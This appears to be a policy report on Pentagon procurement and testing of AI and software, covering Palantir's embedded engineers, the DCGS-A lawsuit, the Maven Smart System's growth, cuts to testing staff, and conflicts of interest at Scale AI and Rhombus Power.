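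Sharing data between Palantir's software and DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence system, was difficult. Colonel Charles Wells, who managed DCGS-A, said that the two systems structured data differently and that connecting them would take fundamental changes. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) reports that GAO agreed in 2013 that the systems weren't fully interoperable, but found that US Special Operations Command had worked out an easy way to move data between them. The Army replied that it had more troops than Special Operations Command and a different mission. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, viewed Palantir's compatibility more favourably that year. Brill says the Army cancelled MITRE's study before it produced a final report.

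Officials also worried about becoming locked in to one company's proprietary product. This worry was reasonable, though DCGS-A itself included proprietary software from IBM and Google.

Costs are hard to compare. Legere maintained that DCGS-A cost no more than a commercial alternative, although her own office had put its cost so far at more than $2.3 billion. Douglas Philippone, who ran Palantir's military sales, claimed that the company could equip all the troops for about $100 million a year. But the Army pointed out in TheBlaze's *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'* (2014) that DCGS-A also included trucks, antennas and other hardware. Brill's figure of nearly $6 billion for the Army's system is probably too high, because GAO gave about that figure for all the services' versions together. In the later lawsuit, Legere testified that she thought "both sides" had misrepresented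 what the two systems could do.

### The lawsuit

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the next version of DCGS-A, including a new way of managing its data. It wanted a single contractor to design and build the system and would reimburse that contractor's costs. Palantir already sold a data platform as a finished product and argued that these terms shut it out. GAO, which also rules on bid protests, rejected Palantir's complaint in May 2016, and the company sued the next month.

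The court decided the case under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to research the market before they invite bids. They must then determine whether a commercial product meets their requirements, could meet them if modified, or could meet them if the agency reasonably changed the requirements. An embedded engineer who urges officials to relax a requirement may therefore be suggesting something they have a legal duty to consider. But they should consider the change for products across the market, not only for those of the engineer's employer.

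The Army had good evidence that commercial software might work. In a 2014 market study commissioned by the Army, MITRE recommended starting with commercial products, and in July 2015 the Army's analysts rated a mix of commercial and custom software the best option. But that same month, the Army concluded in its market research report that the new version "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report listed three features as unavailable, with no supporting analysis, although Army staff had earlier judged Palantir partly able to provide two of them.

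Judge Horn ruled for Palantir in November 2016 and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the Act. She rejected the company's claim of bad faith, which required clear and convincing evidence, and called the changes to the 2012 test report "perhaps unusual". The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). It found that the Army should have known about Palantir's product, citing its 25 installations across the Marine Corps and requests from other military users. The field deployments therefore helped Palantir in court only as evidence that a usable product might exist, and neither court found that the product was better than DCGS-A.

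### The contracts that followed

After lobbying by Palantir, Congress had meanwhile told the Army to use commercial products for its smaller units. In 2018 ATEC tested software from Palantir and Raytheon for use in battalions, partly with operational units at Fort Bliss in Texas. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019) criticised the data from the first phase but found that later test events made up for it well enough to support a contract. The Army chose Palantir in this formal comparison in 2019, ten years after the cancelled laboratory evaluation.

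Palantir also won the contract to replace the system's central data store, and the Army tested the replacement less well. The Army planned a field test with realistic data for June 2021, but the software was immature and the test wasn't ready, so the programme office ran a laboratory test on a small sample instead, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2022). The testing office then refused to approve the Army's plan for an operational test because it relied on observations, surveys, interviews and screenshots, which couldn't show whether the software's picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete.

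ATEC held a less formal test in October 2022. The analysis tools looked promising, but the software had trouble importing data from the required sources. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023) reported that the Army had released the software to users without any operational test except of its cybersecurity. The testing office attributed the lack of testing to the Army not having automated tools for collecting and analysing test data, tools it had recommended since 2014. It didn't attribute it to Palantir's engineers. By October 2024 the Army had rolled the platform out to intelligence units worldwide, according to ExecutiveGov (2024).

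### What satisfied users can show

Soldiers could judge some of what mattered well, including whether a system crashed, how long a map took and whether a newcomer could learn to use the system. ATEC measured much the same faults in DCGS-A a few months after its survey. Special forces and Marine units also chose to buy Palantir when they had an alternative, which is stronger evidence than a good score on a questionnaire. Without Palantir's field staff, fewer soldiers would have had anything to compare DCGS-A with, and Odierno might never have ordered an assessment.

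A soldier looking at a convincing map can't tell which reports are missing from it. The people ATEC surveyed were also existing users, in a war where units had to push to get the software, and Palantir had representatives in the country to help them, so their answers reflect both the software and that support. The support probably doesn't fully explain their answers, because many soldiers disliked DCGS-A even though it had its own support staff and long training courses. Officers also credited Palantir with saving lives. It may have, but the units facing the most bombs had the most reason to ask for it, so even a comparison of casualties would be hard to interpret.

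Palantir urged a panel on procurement reform to have agencies judge software in operation rather than on paper. ATEC had done that, without relying on users' opinions, when it tested an improved DCGS-A in May 2015. Testers planted intercepted calls, reports and images about ten invented story lines, such as a hidden bomb factory, in a database holding terabytes of other material. They then watched whether a brigade's analysts found the clues and drew the right conclusions. The analysts mostly did, though they sometimes placed enemy troops in the wrong unit. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) judged the system effective, and suitable if soldiers had intensive training, but the Army's networks still left it open to cyberattack.

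ATEC could have settled much of the argument in 2012 by giving two groups of analysts the same planted material, with each group using a different system and no vendor staff present. The benefits agency that wants AI summaries of medical files could run a similar test by mixing in files whose diagnoses its doctors have already agreed on. A second round with the vendor's engineer present would show how much the results depended on her.

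## The Maven Smart System: from embedded prototype to standard military software

In 2018, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon asked Palantir to help build a digital map of the battlefield. That map became the Maven Smart System, which commanders now use to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. Palantir's engineers worked beside soldiers while developing the system and deployed with them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Much of its history is secret, so the public evidence shows who set requirements and ran tests only at some stages.

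### The drone-video pilot and Google's exit

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved a small team to apply AI to drone footage, because US drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Work wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had proposed the project and ran it until late 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the demonstration that persuaded Work. For $120,000, a start-up had trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

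The team met that deadline by sending algorithms to special forces in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor later helped the troops get some value from the software, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a more favourable press report that an algorithm sent to the Middle East was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials. Both figures could be right, because an algorithm can recognise most objects and still be wrong in more than half of its alerts. There seems to be no public record of who set a pass mark for the pilot, or whether anyone formally accepted the algorithms.

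Google was an early supplier to Maven, but its employees protested in 2018 and the company decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Maven lost some algorithms but survived fairly easily, probably because most troops still viewed its detections in the video software they already had and didn't have to change how they worked.

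### A platform the customer proposed

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Cukor had hoped Google would build "a kind of Google Earth for war", and that when this didn't happen, he called Palantir and pitched the idea himself. The basic requirement therefore came from an official rather than a vendor's engineer. But Cukor wasn't a neutral buyer, since he had helped introduce Palantir's software in Afghanistan in 2011 and thought highly of it. He also worked with other organisations, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, before Palantir's prototype largely won out. How the prototypes were compared is undocumented.

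The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a research agreement that the Pentagon awarded for other parts of Maven between 2018 and 2020. The contractors drafted their own performance work statements, which set out the results a contract requires and the standards for judging them. The government then based its plans for checking the work on those statements, so it would judge the contractors by standards they had written. This doesn't suggest bad intent, since in research contracts the government often describes a problem and lets bidders propose the solution.

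Government officials kept control over whether to accept the contractors' work. A representative from the Army Research Laboratory reviewed the deliverables with Maven's chief, who also served as the technical monitor, and the two met the contractors every week. The inspector general concluded that they had monitored the work successfully and within the rules, but the Maven team had never formally documented its metrics and procedures. The government's judgement was therefore independent of the suppliers but hardly independent of the programme, because Maven's chief had a large say in whether the project's products were good enough.

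The inspector general reviewed documents and interviewed officials but didn't test any algorithms. The five awards went to the contractor ECS Federal, the testing firm MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University. The evaluation therefore doesn't show who judged Palantir's platform or how.

### Field engineers at the exercises

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying out the Smart System for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account, based on interviews and a visit to a June 2023 exercise. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps officer in charge, set goals for the developers instead of fixed requirements, and the work ran in 90-day cycles. The corps commander judged progress by how efficiently the unit could handle targets.

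At the exercise, Probasco's team watched field engineers teach troops to use the system and note which features the troops found useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers had also worked at the corps' base in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad. They believed that working so closely with the corps let them improve the system faster, and it made them more attached to the unit and its mission. The feedback must have shaped what the developers built next, but nothing in Probasco's account shows the engineers setting the corps' goals or scoring its tests.

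MORSE, which had its own contract, tested the software continuously during development. The exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, served as operational tests. They had typical users and fairly realistic conditions, but they weren't independent, because the corps was judging progress towards goals it had set and the developers were there to help.

In the best-known result from Scarlet Dragon, about 20 people using the Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. However, the published comparison gives no accuracy figures for either group.

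Working closely with the developers did help the soldiers deal with faults. When they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. In these cases, having engineers nearby didn't keep the users from judging the product harshly, and unlike most of the official reviewers in earlier cases, the soldiers could stop using it immediately.

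Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test for the system. The corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces, but the algorithms weren't adapted to snow or tanks. According to Bateman and Manson, staff called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, and the teams gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight. The corps could later pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. However, the retrained models went into use the next morning, so nobody outside the project could have tested them first.

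### How the choice of test images can decide the result

Maven recognized tanks about 60% of the time in clear conditions and 30% in snow, according to figures reported in 2024. The corps' human analysts managed 84%. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

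With differences this large, the choice of test images can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the buyer sets a pass mark of 55%, a figure invented for this example, and uses the 2024 rates:

| Images in clear conditions | Images in snow | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | (0.9 × 60) + (0.1 × 30) | 57% | Pass |
| 50% | 50% | (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 30) | 45% | Fail |

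Both tests use the same algorithm, and nobody has falsified a result. The algorithm passes whenever at least five-sixths of the images are clear. With only 100 images, chance alone would typically move the score by about five points, so a score of 57% would be weak evidence that the true rate was above 55%.

An embedded vendor engineer could make a test easier without meaning to by using the images she already has, which may be mostly clear ones because those are easier to find and label. An official with a deadline could do the same. No source shows that vendor staff did this on Maven, and Palantir's engineers may have had little chance to, because other companies and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency did much of the work on the recognition models.

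The buyer can prevent the problem by fixing the mix of conditions before the test, based on where it expects to use the system. A separate pass mark for each condition would be better still. If each pass mark were 55%, this algorithm would pass in clear weather and fail in snow whatever the mix, and a commander in a northern winter would know not to rely on it.

There seems to be no newer public accuracy figure for recognising tanks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the system has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment but gives no accuracy rate. Manson told Bateman that the Pentagon had adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and showed in summer 2025 that they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. That was a different task on different equipment, so it is little evidence of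 how well Maven recognises tanks.

The newer numbers mostly measure speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warns that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. One officer in her book describes agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If people approve targets like this, their approval adds little protection against the errors of a poorly tested model.

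### From prototype to programme of record

The Pentagon expanded the system quickly after the exercises. In May 2024 it gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). These commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists the contract as a sole-source award with one bid and a ceiling that has since risen from $480 million to $1.275 billion. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence covering all Marines (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*).

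In July 2025 the Army, which had once fought Palantir in court, went further and folded 75 contracts involving the company's software into a single agreement, saying this would reduce costs and speed up delivery (U.S. Army, 2025). The agreement is worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). It covers the Army's wider software and data needs as well as targeting. A single agreement is easier to manage and may well get the Army a better price, but it also leaves fewer occasions when an official has to ask whether a particular use of the software is still worth the money.

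The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. CSIS reports that the Smart System helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Officials would have found it very hard to reject formal adoption.

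Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office had been paying for the licences since 2022, while the geospatial agency handled satellite and drone imagery. The division of management is therefore fairly clear, but no public record shows who wrote the requirements for the version used in Iran, who tested it, who accepted it, or what Palantir's staff did at the commands during the campaign.

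Reviewers outside the programme have examined part of Maven, but their report is classified. The DoW Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the report, which dates from February and covers how the geospatial agency had integrated Maven. In June the inspector general began checking what had happened to open recommendations from that report and four others, which gives the office a way to press officials to act. Whether the reviewers measured accuracy or looked at Palantir's role is unclear from the classified report's title.

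Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. They work at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter controls on military AI, and they are writing about the whole industry. If their concern applies to Maven, even well-staffed government testers would depend on the supplier for that data. The Pentagon has also been cutting its testing staff.

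### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026, Feinberg signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", directing officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services by the end of March 2027. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* describes the memo as an order to find uses for the software. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) quotes narrower wording, which directs officials to fund the services and then look for ways to pay for them until the end of 2028, "as needed". Under either description, the memo starts with the supplier rather than a requirement.

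Feinberg did describe a need in the memo, writing that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions, and that this had already led to improvements. He didn't name any products, and the published passages don't tie the money to the Smart System. Defense One points out that he gave none of the reasons the law accepts for skipping competition, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier. The memo isn't a contract, so officials could still supply a justification when they award the work. About half of the $3.2 billion the government has committed to Palantir since 2024 came through contracts awarded without competition.

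A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos were standard practice and not exclusive to any vendor, but declined to give other examples. Two of her sources said that Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that places private-sector executives inside military procurement, had influenced the memo. If so, this outside influence on what the government buys came through executives and senior officials. Nobody has reported that Palantir's field engineers were involved.

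### Transportation Command's own team

When the Iran war began, US Transportation Command, which transports troops and cargo around the world, moved its own data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its operations centre, where a vendor's engineers might otherwise have sat. The command's specialists normally worked in a separate building and received requests by email. On the floor, they could watch events on the same screens as the staff directing aircraft and ships.

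Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told the team to build a working version of each tool within 24 hours and then refine it with users. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One searched incoming State Department cables for news that might affect the command, such as limits on overflights. Another summarised the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people several hours.

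This is strong evidence that a government team can do much of an embedded vendor engineer's job, at least if it already employs capable specialists. The team had the same access to users and ability to fix a tool on the spot, but its employer wasn't seeking a larger contract. Its knowledge of the command's work also stayed in the government.

However, the team built everything inside the Smart System. Samuelson explained that little else on the market had the same "ontology", Palantir's term for the layer that connects data to the real things it describes, such as a particular aircraft or warehouse. His preference may be sound, but each useful app gives the command another reason to keep paying for Palantir's platform, whether or not a Palantir engineer is present.

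NATO, which bought its own version in 2025, divides the work similarly. Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models, and military users build applications on top of these. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that the officer leading NATO's project counted just under 50 new applications and expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year.

Using government staff doesn't make the evaluation independent either. Samuelson's team built the tools, collected the feedback and decided on improvements, and his account of the results is the only public one. A summary that takes 15 seconds is no use if it leaves out a cable that closes an air base, so someone who hadn't built the tool would need to compare its summaries with the original documents.

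### Does the dependence come from the people or the platform?

Palantir's engineers probably mattered most early on, when they helped turn an officer's idea into software that soldiers liked. Probasco found that leaders in government and industry considered this contact between developers and users essential. Without it, the Smart System might have stayed a prototype. If Palantir withdrew all its field engineers now, the commands would get slower fixes and less help. But they would still have the platform, and they would find it very hard to stop using it because it holds their data and they are used to working with it.

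Ownership is a large part of the reason. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir owns the Smart System and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. The encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* describes a more balanced deal, in which the company kept its core platform and the government got the rights to the Maven-specific logic on top. The two accounts are compatible, but the government's rights would help it leave Palantir only if another platform could run that logic or the government had staff who could rewrite it.

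The military is also giving up its alternatives. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that the Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves money and spares analysts from copying information between screens. Cukor has said that before such technology, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Having everything in one place makes the platform valuable, but it is also part of why the military depends on it. A government-owned platform would be hard to leave for the same reason, though no company could then use that difficulty to negotiate a higher price.

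The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a useful comparison because the obstacles it exposed were technical. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the military's classified networks and supplied the Smart System's language functions. After the two sides fell out in early 2026 over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove it. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the department had relied on one AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. In October, Toh and Mullins still couldn't tell whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Palantir says its platform works with many companies' models, which should make the next change of model easier but wouldn't make Palantir itself easier to replace.

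Maven also shows that a buyer can keep competition for some parts of a system and lose it for others. During the exercises, ECS added and dropped companies, and the programme sometimes gave several vendors the same task, including two designers of user interfaces. Competition over the interface declined once Palantir became its main supplier. The recognition models were easier to replace because the software that displayed their detections could also display those of a competing model.

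The benefits agency that wants AI summaries of medical files would remove one conflict of interest by hiring its own engineers, but it might still depend just as much on the vendor. Before those engineers build their first tool, the agency would need the right to export its files, test results and application logic in a form another supplier could use. It should also try the export while it still has another system to fall back on.

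## The Pentagon's own testers: staffing, dependence and two adverse findings

Maven's public record seldom shows who tested the system, and the Pentagon now has fewer people overseeing such tests than in early 2025. In May 2025 it cut its operational test office by more than half. A separate division that promotes the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. These shortages give embedded vendor engineers more influence, whether or not they seek it, because fewer officials can check what they say.

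Government assessors have still objected to AI systems in at least two recent cases. One was a forecasting service from Rhombus Power, a company that used well-connected advisers to reach senior officers. The other was a command network that Anduril, Palantir and other firms were building for the Army. The firms' engineers were working closely with soldiers when the Army's assessor objected, and the Army says it then dealt with the faults.

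### Vendors that monitored themselves

The Pentagon had trouble checking vendors' AI well before the 2025 cuts. It adopted principles for responsible AI in 2020, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, turned them into guidelines for suppliers. Vendors filled in worksheets explaining, for example, how they would evaluate a system's performance and stop anyone manipulating it. DIU reviewed the results in 2022. Toh and Ayoub report that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

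A vendor could benefit from this without having an engineer inside the Pentagon. It could send in a half-empty worksheet from its own office, much as Deepwater's contractor certified its own electronics. DIU deserves some credit for examining its process and recording an unflattering result. But it took the guidelines off its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub say it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

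Officials have also failed to decide what would count as a good result. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for an augmented-reality headset. The next year the Pentagon's inspector general found that programme officials hadn't defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most soldiers who used it had reported at least one physical impairment. Extra testers would have helped little until the Army set a standard to test against.

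### The operational test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983, after the military had fielded or nearly fielded several weapons that didn't work. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which gives the office some protection from the services whose weapons it judges. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink.

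The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which gives the clearest account of the cuts. GAO found that 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). At the time, a defence official gave the trade press a lower figure of 82 civilians, plus 12 military staff (Defense News, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). The order allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, so even on the official's figures the office lost about half its people.

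The office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber team had nine posts, down from ten before the order, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It removed some because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even so, it had almost four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the order. This is a rough measure, since some posts are administrative. The office's staff told GAO they had been given more programmes,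 programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both.

GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Such a case would be hard to find because the people who might have documented the fault are gone.

Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Much of it came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the Pentagon's raw test data. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the remaining staff had no access to the institute's central data store for roughly two months. The government's own testers had left their evidence with a contractor, so they lost access to it when the contract ended. The institute doesn't sell weapons,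 so relying on it didn't create a conflict of interest like a vendor's. GAO has suggested that the Pentagon may need its own data store.

The office's oversight is weakest for equipment the Pentagon buys quickly. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips many of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly put middle-tier programmes under the office's oversight, and staff feared that the services might choose this route or other rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing. AI systems often start as rapid prototypes, so weak oversight here probably matters more for them than for ships.

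Outsiders can now see less of the office's remaining work. The lawmakers wrote that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The public learned from such reports that the Army had released Palantir's replacement for its intelligence data store without a proper operational test. The lawmakers also asked whether industry representatives had helped to choose which programmes the office would stop overseeing, but offered no evidence that they had. Hegseth and his officials made the known decisions, and no account of the cuts says that vendors' embedded engineers took part.

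### The department's case for speed

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation and missed a deadline to report on its effects.

His broader argument is stronger than the one about savings. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that troops who wait years for better equipment are also in danger. The Army's long dispute with Palantir over intelligence software supports this argument, since soldiers waited years for a better system and the delay did little to improve the testing.

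In January, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that applies the same reasoning to software (Department of War, 2026). The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is written into law. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board meets every month, and quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Hegseth listed testing, data sharing, contracting and security approvals for software among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the team can also take delays to the deputy defence secretary.

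The board can't waive operational tests that Congress requires for the largest programmes. But many smaller purchases are probably tested only because Pentagon policy requires it, and the board can waive that policy. A waiver could be sensible if a rule written for tanks doesn't suit a chatbot. Without a public list of what the board has waived and why, it is hard to judge whether it is using this power well.

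The strategy also calls for the military to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. That is enough time for independent testing only if the buyer has prepared. Suppose the benefits agency that wants AI to summarise medical files already has 500 files whose diagnoses its doctors have agreed on. It could run a new model on them in a day and have people mark the summaries within a couple of weeks. If it first had to collect the files, find the doctors and settle the pass mark, 30 days would be too short, and it would have only the vendor's test results. A short deadline therefore makes a permanent testing staff more valuable, but the Pentagon cut its testing staff before setting the deadline.

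Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, make a similar criticism, although they think it was right to remove many of the barriers. They argue that hurried evaluation could slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and work around models whose faults haven't been identified. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Having more suppliers should make each one easier to replace, but it also means more models to test.

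A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day deadline. It also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but named no office to ensure this and provided no money. The department had promised initial demonstrations of its most important AI projects by July but missed that deadline, so speeding up approvals evidently didn't remove every cause of delay.

Vendors have their own reasons to want good tests. During a Navy exercise off California, drone boats running Anduril's software were so hard to coordinate that the Navy stopped work for a safety review. Anduril said it later fixed the problem. After that episode and crashes of its drones in Army and Air Force tests, the company acknowledged the value of finding faults in controlled settings rather than in the field.

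### Three of ten posts

The Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's AI office supports rules for using AI, tools for evaluating it and technical guidance. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including specialists in systems engineering and ethics. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, GAO reported in October 2026 that the division had filled only three of the ten posts as of February.

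The division was also behind on the plan it was meant to coordinate. The Pentagon had set itself 64 tasks in 2022, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. It had completed about 55%, short of its target of 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025. A council that coordinated the work had stopped meeting for months. These details come from Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. GAO also found that the AI office counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether the military was using AI more responsibly as a result.

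Because of the vacancies, an officer who needs to know how to test a language model has fewer people to ask, and a vendor's engineer working nearby will usually have an answer. Military AI can still be tested, since the division writes guidance and the services run most tests.

The AI office has changed since 2025 in ways that may make the division's job harder. In August that year, the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also houses the team that removes barriers to AI. The same official now oversees the people who develop evaluation guidance and those who waive testing rules. The AI office describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver technology quickly (CDAO). It has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, following the administration's new name for AI. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the department has "moved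 beyond experimental prototypes" (Soldier Systems Daily). There seems to be no newer public count of how many of the division's ten posts are filled.

However, Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. The office's director is also trying to create senior posts to replace some of those it lost. In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's testing policies, including involving testers when officials first plan a purchase. The department fully agreed with seven, but by the following August it had carried out none, according to the lawmakers' letter.

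### Scale AI's two roles

An agency with too few testers can hire outside help, but the companies that know how to test AI often have their own products to sell. Scale AI, best known for preparing training data, began a pilot project with the Pentagon's AI office in February 2024 to develop tests of AI for military use. Much of the work involves benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring that let officials compare models. Scale is also working with Anduril and Microsoft to build AI tools for the US military commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes both projects.

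The combination could produce all three kinds of organisational conflict of interest. Scale might design a benchmark around the tasks its own tools do well, which would bias the ground rules. If the Pentagon then used the benchmark on those tools, Scale would in effect be helping to judge its own work. It might also learn how rivals' models performed before competing against them. The benchmark could be biased without anyone cheating. A team that has spent a year building software to summarise intelligence reports will think of summarising tasks more readily, when it writes test questions, than of problems its software was never meant to solve.

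There is no public evidence that Scale has skewed a test, and the Pentagon had good reasons to hire it, since people who build AI tools know a lot about how those tools fail. Contract terms can keep a company's testers apart from its sales staff, but the published accounts don't show what terms Scale accepted. Even so, a rival that scored badly could reasonably doubt the result, and an official without technical staff could not answer the complaint.

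The Federation's memo recommends that the Pentagon build on the pilot but write and run the tests itself, partly because officials know about classified threats and missions that a vendor can't fully reproduce. It doesn't accuse Scale of bias. It also proposes that the department keep the benchmarks in a central store, deliberately attack models before using them, and measure how well people work with the AI as well as how well the AI does alone. It suggests raising the testing and research budget by $10 million, which is less than 1% of the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract.

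Scale's conflict comes from holding two contracts, so it would be the same if the Pentagon stopped vendors from embedding engineers. Scale could still be writing tests for the market it sells to.

### Rhombus Power's forecasts

Rhombus Power, a Palo Alto company, sells AI meant to predict attacks, missile launches and other military events. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, has said it forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. The company also claimed to have predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead.

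POGO, a watchdog group, examined these claims in October 2026 in *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. Drawing on military assessments, emails, and accounts from government officials and former employees, it found that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff at one or more military commands believed the company was trying to use its relationships with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures.

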